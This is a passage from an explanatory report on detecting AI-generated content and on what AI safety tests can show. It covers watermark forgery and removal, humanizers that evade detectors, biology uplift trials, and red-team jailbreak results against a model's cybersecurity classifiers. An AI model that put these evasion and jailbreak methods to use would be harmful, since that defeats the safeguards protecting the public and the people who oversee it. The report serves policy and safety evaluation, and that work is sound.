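Signed metadata works differently because it attaches the evidence to the file. Under C2PA, an industry standard that camera makers also use, the developer's software adds a note about the file's origin and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Anthropic attaches such notes to images and other supported files that Claude makes or processes. The notes help people show where a file came from, but they do little to stop someone from hiding it. Text copied out of a chat window doesn't include the note.

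### A limit on detection

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any detector can separate AI text from human text. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources. Any rule for flagging texts flags some share of AI texts and some share of human texts, and TV is the largest value of the first share minus the second that any possible rule achieves. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if a rule can separate them perfectly.

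The limit applies to a standard measure of detectors called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text, counting a tie as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The theorem states that

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof uses the definition of TV, which implies that the detection rate at any cut-off can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. The detection rate also can't exceed 100%. Plotting the highest possible detection rate against every false positive rate gives a curve, and the area under it is the right-hand side of the formula.

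If TV is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595, barely better than chance. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector could catch more than 11% of the AI texts. Catching 90% of them at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89. AUROC would make a poor pass mark because it averages over all cut-offs, including ones no school would accept. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still catch fewer than 70% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

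The theorem doesn't determine how large TV is for real models, and nobody can measure it directly because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve. In one test, they trained small networks to imitate an artificial language and found that the larger ones came closer to it. In another, they replaced the vocabulary with five groups of tokens and compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text. The estimated distance fell as the model grew.

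This evidence is suggestive at best. Collapsing a vocabulary into five groups discards most of the differences a detector could use, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Developers now train chatbots to be helpful assistants as well as to imitate human writing, and the assistant training can give a chatbot's writing recognisable habits. TV could therefore stay large for a chatbot's default style but shrink for a model trained to imitate a particular writer.

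The theorem mainly limits content-only detectors. A watermark deliberately increases the distance between the two sources, so Sadasivan and colleagues accept that the limit for marked text can be close to 1. Checking text against a log of the model's output also avoids the low limit, as long as the text stays close to what the model produced. The theorem does not apply to signed metadata, because the checker reads the metadata rather than the text.

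The limit also applies to watermarks once text is reworded. If a program paraphrases a passage much as people would, a watermark detector must either miss many of the program's versions or wrongly flag many of the people's. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also cites a 2024 proof that, in general, no watermark can survive every rewrite that keeps the meaning. A gate could still require a detector to withstand particular paraphrasing programs or a given amount of editing, but it couldn't reasonably require one that nobody can evade.

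### Why more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a checker often has more than one text to judge. Suppose a weak detector flags 55% of AI-written posts and 45% of human ones. The detector is nearly useless on a single post. But if a social media account has published 400 independent posts, it should flag about 220 if an AI wrote them and about 180 if a person did. A checker who accuses accounts with more than 200 flagged posts would catch about 98% of the AI-run accounts and wrongly accuse about 2% of the human ones.

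Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if two sources differ at all, the total variation (TV) distance between collections of independent samples from them approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of samples needed to tell the sources apart grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance quadruples the number needed. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Longer texts help for the same reason, and the watermark score above also grows with length.

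Sadasivan and colleagues object that independent samples are often unavailable. A teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment 50 times, and the sentences within one essay depend on each other. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples, but the checker then needs more samples. A person may also write some of a bot account's posts.

Both theorems are correct, but they apply to different users. A platform looking for automated accounts can collect enough posts to make a weak detector useful, while a teacher with one short essay usually can't. More text helps content-only detectors and watermarks, but it can't make up for a log entry the developer never kept or a note someone has deleted. A pass mark would therefore have to specify how much text the detector gets.

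### Forging a watermark

An attacker may want to make human writing look like the output of a particular company's model, perhaps to embarrass the company or get a student into trouble. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that this is possible without the watermark's key. They queried a model that used Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark a million times and recorded which words tended to follow which. From this they estimated which words the watermark favours after each of 181 common English words, and they built a tool that helps a person write with those lists. The detector scored the forgeries as more likely to be AI-made than the model's genuine output.

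The developer can make the lists harder to learn by basing each one on several previous words instead of one, because an attacker must then study many more combinations. But changing a single word then disrupts the lists for several words after it, which makes the mark easier to remove. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using two or three previous words in the simple version of their design. They also suggest switching at random between several secret keys. A checker must then test the text against each key and raise the cut-off to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

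### Who should hold the key

In these designs, the same key creates the watermark and checks for it. If the developer publishes the key, anyone can check a document privately, but anyone can also forge the mark or edit a text until the score drops. If the developer keeps the key secret, people have to send it their documents for checking. Fairoze and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants to know whether an AI model wrote a summary of her medical record without sharing it. They also ask why a court should trust a company to check a text that the company is accused of producing.

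A free checking service could let the public test content for a watermark while keeping the key secret. The service would still need the query limits that GPAI proposed, and outsiders would have to trust that the watermark exists.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to check this for Claude without the key. In a published test, a model copies a sentence containing a string of digits and then chooses one of four words. If a watermark is present, changing the digits should shift the choice. Desyatirikov tried ten versions of the test on a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked, and none detected a watermark. Experiments on an open model showed one possible reason. If the software treats the digits in the prompt as text it has already marked, it doesn't mark the word that the test measures, even though the watermark works elsewhere.

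A redesigned test found a shift in Claude Fable but not in two related models that Anthropic had listed as unmarked. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of about the same size. After Anthropic listed the two related Claude models as watermarked, one of them began to show a shift like Fable's and refused no requests, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation. The tests took thousands of queries and still did not prove that a watermark was present, so a regulator judging a secret watermark should have access to the key or to a checking service it can test thoroughly.

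Fairoze and colleagues avoid the shared key by using a digital signature. The model writes an opening passage, and the software signs it with a private key. The software then hides the signature in the text that follows, redrawing a few words at a time until a public formula turns them into the next bit of the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only the developer can sign a new passage. A forger could still paste a long signed passage into a false document, and the check would show only that the passage was genuine. Detection also requires a long enough stretch of text to survive word for word, so small edits throughout a document can prevent it.

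The image watermarking system in *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) involves a similar trade-off. It hides a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. The system derives the pattern from a secret key, the prompt and other settings, then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the developer followed this procedure without revealing the key. A quick check measures only the pattern. It tolerates ordinary compression but relies on the developer's honesty. The full check also requires the proof, which is tied to the exact pixels, so a compressed copy fails unless the developer issues a new proof. Ko and Kim contrast this with C2PA, where a signature alone can't prove that the developer embedded a watermark.

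Both systems make a positive result much harder to fake, but neither stops someone from altering an item to hide its origin. So neither would meet a release requirement for a detector that anyone can run, that still works after heavy editing, and whose positive results no one can fake.

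## How detectors have fared against evasion and false alarms

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI released a free public tool for recognising AI-written text. On a set of difficult English passages, it flagged 26% of those written by AI and 9% of those written by humans, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The company had already set the cut-off to keep false positives low. It warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and much worse in languages other than English, and that it should not be the main basis for any decision. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July because of its low accuracy.

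Other detectors of that year wrongly flagged some groups of writers much more often than others. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of these essays as machine-written, but they flagged few essays by American eighth-graders. Many early tools used predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words and more common ones.

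Early detectors also failed against simple evasion. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text*, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that an automatic paraphraser cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70% to under 5%, at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. Searching a log of the model's output still identified 80% to 97% of paraphrased passages, and Knott and colleagues cited this work when they judged logging more resistant to evasion. In *How Reliable Are AI-Generated-Text Detectors?*, Kumarage, Sheth and colleagues (2023) showed that a model could also learn to write text that evades detectors without later rewriting. DetectGPT's F1 score, which reflects both missed AI text and false alarms, fell by about 22%, and a trained classifier's fell by about 42%.

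### Commercial detectors on unaltered text

The best commercial detectors are now far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality, along with an open classifier trained on GPT-2's output. The study used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and novels, and had four models each write a matching set. At a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1% to 3% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed up to 3% of the AI ones. Originality wrongly flagged 0.1% but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. The open classifier flagged 95% of the human passages.

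Jabarian and Imas also suggest a way to compare detectors that would suit a pass mark. A policymaker chooses the highest acceptable false positive rate, adjusts every detector to meet it, and compares how much AI text each one still catches. Only Pangram could meet a limit of 0.5% without missing much more AI text. They tried limits as low as 0.01%, but their sample is too small to verify a rate that low. A detector that makes no mistakes on 1,992 human passages could still have a true false positive rate of about 0.15%.

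A larger test covering current models, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), used about 36,000 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram's latest version flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts as AI-written. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon, given only each text and a request to judge who wrote it, flagged one. Both caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. One of the researchers works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, but a separate check had similar results. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts from RAID, a large 2024 benchmark for text detectors, and caught every text that the researchers generated with recent models. This check didn't use the AI texts in RAID that were altered to fool detectors.

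Desai and colleagues gave the same 860 documents to 72 models. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. So far, stronger models have become better at both writing AI prose and recognising it, which counts against the prediction that content-only detectors would steadily fail as generators improved. The finding applies mainly to text in a model's usual style.

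Identifying which developer's model wrote a text is harder than recognising that AI wrote it, and the proposed rule would make each developer responsible for its own model. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, the models that Desai and colleagues tested were right at most 35% of the time, and they usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude. A small developer could therefore show that a detector recognises its model's output as AI-made, but not that the detector can trace the output to that model.

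### Text rewritten to avoid detection

Several companies sell "humanizers", programs that reword AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. When Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on text reworded by one humanizer, Pangram still detected nearly all the long passages and somewhat fewer of the short ones, but GPTZero missed about half or more of the passages in most categories.

Another humanizer reduced detection much more. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash produce three versions of each of 642 academic abstracts, two by rewriting the abstract and one by writing a new abstract from the article. Pangram caught 97% of the newly written abstracts and GPTZero caught about 85%. After the humanizer reworded all the AI versions, each detector missed at least 96% of them. Evidence that a detector resists humanizers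 therefore applies only to the humanizers tested.

A detector that performs well may not do so for long. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined a public leaderboard on which seven commercial detectors score the output of 11 commercial humanizers every month. In October 2026, the detectors' average estimate of the probability that a human had written the text ranged from 13% for the least effective humanizer to 96% for the most effective. The least effective humanizer came from the same company as the one that beat Pangram and GPTZero in the test by Karr and colleagues. The two tests used different texts, settings and detectors, so it isn't clear that detectors had caught up with that product, but a regulator who relied on either result alone would have been badly misled about how well it evades detection.

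Humanizers often make text less accurate when they rewrite it to evade detection. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived the rewriting. Depending on the humanizer, the rewriting changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most changes were to quoted phrases, but ten of the 11 humanizers also altered a number or a name in at least a fifth of the documents. These errors matter more to someone mass-producing news articles than to a student, who can correct one essay by hand.

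Knott and colleagues hoped that small companies could build on open-source detectors, but these currently look like a poor basis. Wang and colleagues had AI models rewrite 92 passages by US federal agencies in a stereotypical AI style, and set each detector's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Two well-known open methods, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, then detected only 5% and 8% of the AI versions. Both did worse than chance on versions by 2026 models. A general-purpose decision model called Jev detected 73%, and 57% after a humanizer had reworked the text. But at its ordinary cut-off, Jev wrongly flagged 24% of the human originals.

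### Human writing that AI has polished

A detector can correctly report that AI was used on a text and still mislead the person reading the result. When Gemini rewrote existing abstracts to improve their prose, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013 to 2015 papers and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025 papers. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Karr and colleagues treat these rewrites as a stand-in for the language help that many universities allow, and conclude that honest users of AI run a higher risk of punishment than cheats who use a humanizer. However, they instructed Gemini to actually rewrite the abstracts, so the figures probably overstate the risk to someone who uses AI only to correct grammar.

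Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but on originals from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. The rates varied widely by subject. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts but only 2% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues found that detector scores rise with long words and academic vocabulary, which could put some fields at a disadvantage. But neither detector flagged the older theology abstracts, so undisclosed AI help seems the likelier explanation for much of the increase. Nobody can check this, because the authors' use of AI is unknown.

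Measuring false positives requires deciding how much AI editing makes a text AI-written. Desai and colleagues could not score Pangram on AI-edited human text because its definition differs from the benchmarks'. One benchmark counts a text as AI prose after edits to about 2% of its words, whereas Pangram does so only when the editing passes a threshold. Pangram and GPTZero also offer a "mixed" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates when only the "AI" label counts, but counting "mixed" as AI and accepting low-confidence results raised GPTZero's rate tenfold.

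It is still unclear whether detectors falsely flag non-native writers more often than others. Karr and colleagues did not test multilingual writers as a group, and the near-zero false-alarm rate that Desai and colleagues report covers only English texts. A small group can have a much higher rate even when the overall rate is near zero. Even if detectors no longer mistake non-native writers' own prose for a machine's, they may now flag students' work because AI translated or polished it. A release gate would need separate error rates for non-native writers, on both unaided and AI-polished work.

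### Accusing a person and measuring a trend

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000 and students wrote 9,000.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 26% | 9% | 260 | 810 | 24% |
| A good detector | 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, as tested by Desai and colleagues | 97% | 0.01% | 970 | 1 | 99.9% |
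| The good detector, if every cheat uses an effective humanizer | 4% | 1% | 40 | 90 | 31% |

When cheating students evade the detector, most of the correct flags disappear but all the wrong ones remain, so each remaining flag is weaker evidence of cheating. Permitted editing also weakens the evidence by adding wrong flags. If 1,000 of the honest students had AI rewrite their prose with the university's permission, and the detector flagged 64% of them, it would add 640 flags for students who had broken no rule.

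The same detectors can measure quite accurately how common AI writing is. The good detector flags 990 of the 10,000 essays, or 9.9%, when the true share is 10%. Even OpenAI's classifier flags 10.7%, because it happens to miss almost as many AI essays as it wrongly flags human ones. A researcher who knows both error rates can calculate the true share even when the errors don't cancel out, by subtracting the false positive rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. For OpenAI's classifier, this gives (10.7 − 9) / (26 − 9), or 10%. But the calculation can't identify which 810 of the 1,070 flagged students wrote their own essays.

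*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two tools disagreed on 118, and in 108 of those cases Pangram had labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human. The verdict on a single journalist could therefore depend on which tool the editor had bought. Either tool could still show AI use rising from year to year if its error rates stayed constant, but wider use of humanizers could change those rates and make AI use appear to fall while it was rising.

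In May 2026, critics accused a contender for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The writer was cleared of misconduct and won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was only a few months early, because current models are as accurate as specialised detectors. These models' error rates make a flag from one of them much stronger evidence than it used to be. But an accused writer also needs a way to respond, and drafts or a conversation about the work can provide evidence that a detector's score doesn't.

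### Images, video and audio

Detectors of AI images have a much weaker record. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested 12 open detectors, many of which had scored almost perfectly on their developers' own benchmarks. On a mixed set of modern AI and real images, the best reached an AUROC of only 0.624, and five did worse than chance. With false positives held to 1%, none caught more than 3.8% of the AI images.

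Von Stryk and Keuper also ran the detectors on about 9,000 real smartphone photographs. With cut-offs based on the modern images, the detectors wrongly flagged between 17% and 91% of the photographs. These rates are higher than they had to be because each cut-off was set where misses and false alarms were equally common, which guarantees many false alarms from a weak detector. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms, but the detectors would then catch almost no generated images. Most of the photographs came from phones made before 2018, so the test provides little evidence about newer phones, whose built-in AI processing could make the problem worse.

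Some commercial image tools do better. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political images and videos that had circulated on social media. Nine commercial tools were between 49% and 94% accurate on the images. The most accurate, Reality Defender, missed 5.5% of the fakes, and its figures imply that it wrongly flagged about four of some 32 real images, or roughly 12%. Because 86% of the images were fake, labeling every image fake would have been 86% accurate, and only four of the nine tools beat that.

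Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 systems on 100 deliberately difficult images in *VendorBench-100*. They also found that commercial tools generally did best, ahead of general-purpose models and open detectors. Some systems separated real from fake images well but had badly chosen default cut-offs, so an ordinary user would have got poor results. Only 21 of the images were real, so one mistake on them changes a tool's false positive rate by almost five percentage points. A regulator would need a far larger sample to enforce a 1% limit on false positives.

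Many open detectors also fail to catch face swaps, which put one person's face on another's body. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 face swaps and tested six detectors. Fewer than half of the detectors exceeded an AUROC of 0.6, and ordinary image compression could lower performance significantly. Despite its title, the study simulated real conditions in a laboratory. Both researchers work for Sumsub, an identity-verification company.

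Fake video is even harder to detect. None of the three commercial video tools that Lin and colleagues tested did better than simply labelling every video fake, and one labelled 66% of the fakes as real. In *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026), some detectors scored an AUROC of around 0.94 on general video but only about 0.5 on videos of faces. A developer using one of these detectors could therefore report an excellent score by testing it only on general video.

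Detectors may also miss the fakes that people find most convincing. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports that a detector called BusterX++ caught 3.9% of 633 AI-made videos, which were selected from about 16,000 because all five human reviewers took them for real. That rate doesn't apply to AI video in general, because the sample included only the most deceptive examples, but people most need a detector for videos like these.

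There is less evidence on audio, and it resembles the evidence on video. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that had circulated online in 2024 and found that open audio detectors' AUROC was about 48% lower on this material than on earlier benchmarks.

### Removing watermarks from images

Watermarks avoid many of these problems as long as nobody tries to remove them. A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, invited people to remove watermarks from images while keeping the image quality high. The organisers counted a watermark as surviving if a detector could still find it at a false positive rate of 0.1%, according to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025). *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the team that came fifth out of 65 removed the watermark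 from all 150 test images with little loss of quality.

Contestants could check their progress against a leaderboard several times a day, which a real attacker might not be able to do. *ProxyEraseAgent* (2026) describes an attack that works from a single marked image, without access to the watermark's detector. The attack succeeded an average of 94.8% of the time across 11 watermarking systems. One system could still resist much better than the rest, so a developer should have the chance to show that its own does. Until it does, a regulator now has good reason to assume that determined people can remove the developer's image watermark.

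### What a release gate could accept now

The evidence would support some narrow claims about reliability, mostly about text that nobody has altered.

| Medium and method | Claim a gate could accept | Claim it should not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Text straight from the model, content-only detector | Catches at least 95% of longer English passages and wrongly flags under 0.1% of human ones, in the kinds of writing tested | Works equally well in all languages and for all groups of writers |
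| Text reworded by a program, content-only detector | Measured detection rates for named humanizers on a stated date | Resists humanizers in general |
| Text, watermark | A calculated false positive rate and a minimum length, for unedited text | Survives thorough rewriting |
| Text, private log | A measured detection rate after a stated amount of rewording, for a hosted model | Works once the weights are public |
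| Images, content-only detector | Error rates on a large, recent and varied set, as supporting evidence | Reliable enough to be the only safeguard |
| Images, watermark | The mark is present and survives ordinary compression | Resists deliberate removal |
| Video and audio, content-only detector | None strong enough to decide a release | Reliable on whatever people share online |

A release requirement that tested detectors only on unaltered English text would be easy to meet. A developer could probably pass with somebody else's detector, since Pangram and the strongest general-purpose models already recognise output from many companies. Such a requirement would confirm something useful but change little. Knott and colleagues propose a stricter standard that would also cover text altered by the humanizers now on sale. Few developers could honestly meet it for text, and probably none could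 for open-weight models.

Any test result would also need a date and a version number. Jabarian and Imas expect detectors, models and humanizers to keep overtaking one another, and recommend routine public audits, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks. A test on the day of release can't replace those audits, because a new humanizer could evade the detector a month later, when the model would already be in use.

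## What a passed safety test can show

A developer that says its model has passed a safety test may be claiming any of three things: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that it has the ability but safeguards stop people from misusing it, or that it won't act harmfully on its own. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. A weak chatbot may be too poor at biology to help anyone make a weapon, even though users can easily get around its refusals. Anthropic believes the model underlying Fable 5 could help dangerous people, and relies on safeguards to prevent this.

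Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that a model lacks an ability, testers must try hard to draw it out and fail. To show that safeguards work, skilled attackers must try to get past them and fail. To show that a model won't act harmfully, testers must give it a chance and a reason to do so and see that it doesn't. In every case, the evidence is that something did not happen, so a pass means little unless people seriously tried to make it happen.

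### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a clean record rules out only the failure rates that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies

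(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model completes n independent trials without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in ten million similar requests. Testers would need about 30 million clean trials to show, with the same confidence, that the model fails no more than about once in ten million requests.

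Safety test results are often not a clear pass or fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a standard test of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to between 97% and 98.5% of the requests, depending on how testers accessed the model. Most developers could not meet a pass mark of zero failures on a test that broad, so a regulator would have to decide which failures matter most.

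The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. An experiment on much simpler tasks shows that asking the same question many times breaks the first assumption. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

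If those 16 answers had been independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would have got them all right only about 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions, which they often got wrong on every try. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, though they rarely failed on the other three. Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that earlier models got wrong, so their error rates don't apply to everyday use. But because errors can cluster in this way, a safety test that repeats ten questions 100 times each reveals much less than one with a thousand different questions, and a safe answer to one wording doesn't guarantee a safe answer to a slightly different one.

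Attackers take advantage of this clustering. Suppose a safeguard fails on one prompt in 100,000. Ordinary users who sent ten million varied requests would hit the weak point about 100 times, mostly without noticing. An attacker who found it could use it repeatedly and post it online for others. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so every attempt depends on the ones before. The failure rate on a random sample of requests is therefore a poor measure of what a determined person can get from the model. Testers can instead measure how much time and skill it takes to find a weak point.

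Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can succeed by trying many times. If a safeguard fails at random 0.3% of the time, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

### Showing that a model lacks an ability

Developers could once cite low scores on biology benchmarks as evidence that a model was not dangerous. According to a post for METR (2026), models now outperform experts on most of these benchmarks, so the scores can no longer rule out a risk. Mythos 5, for example, scored 0.56 on a test of practical virology knowledge on which experts averaged 0.22. Such a score doesn't prove that the model could help someone make a virus. Laboratory work also takes physical skill, so researchers have to watch people attempt it to find out whether the model helps.

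*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

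The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

Despite this result, the models may still have helped. The AI group did better on four of the trial's five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

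The trial also does not show how dangerous later models are. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks of the trial. Models and specialized biology tools have improved since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, which might involve people who are better at using AI. But the trial supplied a laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a novice working in secret would face obstacles that these participants did not.

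Novices gained much more from AI on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. On three of the four task sets that had expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. A regulator who saw only this study would worry far more than one who saw only the laboratory trial. Both kinds of evidence are relevant, because a biological attack requires planning as well as laboratory work.

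### When testers don't try hard enough

In Zhang's study, the models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture, although a model might have spotted a problem in one. Trials like these measure the model and its users together, so they can be a fair guide to what typical novices could do now, but they may underestimate what a model could do for someone who knows how to use it.

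Testers can also underrate a model by giving it too little time or poor tools. AISI, the British testing institute, said Mythos 5 would probably do better on the institute's simulated hacking attacks if it were allowed to process more text. Anthropic found that software errors had slightly lowered an earlier model's scores on some biology tests. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5 improved on nearly every measure when Anthropic gave it reports on eight earlier attempts by another model and 24 hours of computing instead of two. A failed attempt to draw out an ability is therefore good evidence that the model lacks it only if the testers had roughly the resources of a serious attacker.

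Anthropic made a stronger effort in an exercise that paired six biologists with AI specialists. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist outperformed every pair that had one. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

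Anthropic considered this strong evidence that Mythos 5 was close to the higher of its two biology thresholds, which concerns new weapons. But it judged that the model had not reached that threshold, because the model rarely had original ideas and would carry out plans even after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic said the decision was much less clear than for earlier models. Six pairs are a small sample, and nobody checked the designs in a laboratory. Another evaluator could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion, so the "pass" depended heavily on Anthropic's judgement.

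### Showing that safeguards hold

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers work in two stages. A probe screens every conversation using the model's internal activity and sends anything suspicious to a separate AI model. The two results together determine whether to block the conversation. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to a less capable model, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful conversations, then added attacks generated by its automated testing systems.

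On a benchmark for writing attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flags came after an average of 27 turns, so a safeguard that catches nearly every attack may still let the model help with the early steps.

Anthropic also had people and automated systems attack the safeguards before release. Testers looked above all for a universal jailbreak, which unlocks most or all harmful cyber tasks, whereas a task-specific jailbreak unlocks only one.

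| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some multi-step attacks; no reliable way to complete long ones |
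| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, and about five on another method | A working attack on a Firefox flaw; none universal |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks on a ransomware task |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short hacking tasks |

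These results are good evidence that Fable 5 was hard to misuse for hacking. The automated attacker had completed 57% of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. But the 1,000 hours of public testing provide limited reassurance, because the contestants attacked a different model, could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface, and could not go back a step after a block. A real attacker with an ordinary paid account could automate attacks and go back a step, unless Anthropic noticed and closed the account.

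AISI's result also shows that a test's outcome can depend on who runs it. Another outside tester tried 30 published jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. AISI's experts devised their own jailbreak and got the model to answer single harmful requests within hours. A regulator who relied only on the first test would have thought the safeguards much stronger than they were.

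Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it has said that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Amazon researchers soon found a narrower bypass. A safety test can provide evidence of how much expert effort an attack takes, and a regulator could set a pass mark in those terms. The pass mark would have to be higher for biological weapons than for routine hacking, because a state or a well-funded group might spend months on an attack.

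Showing that a model resists jailbreaks also doesn't show that people can't misuse it. Anthropic thought a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Testing the classifiers would not reduce that risk.

### The cost of a wide margin

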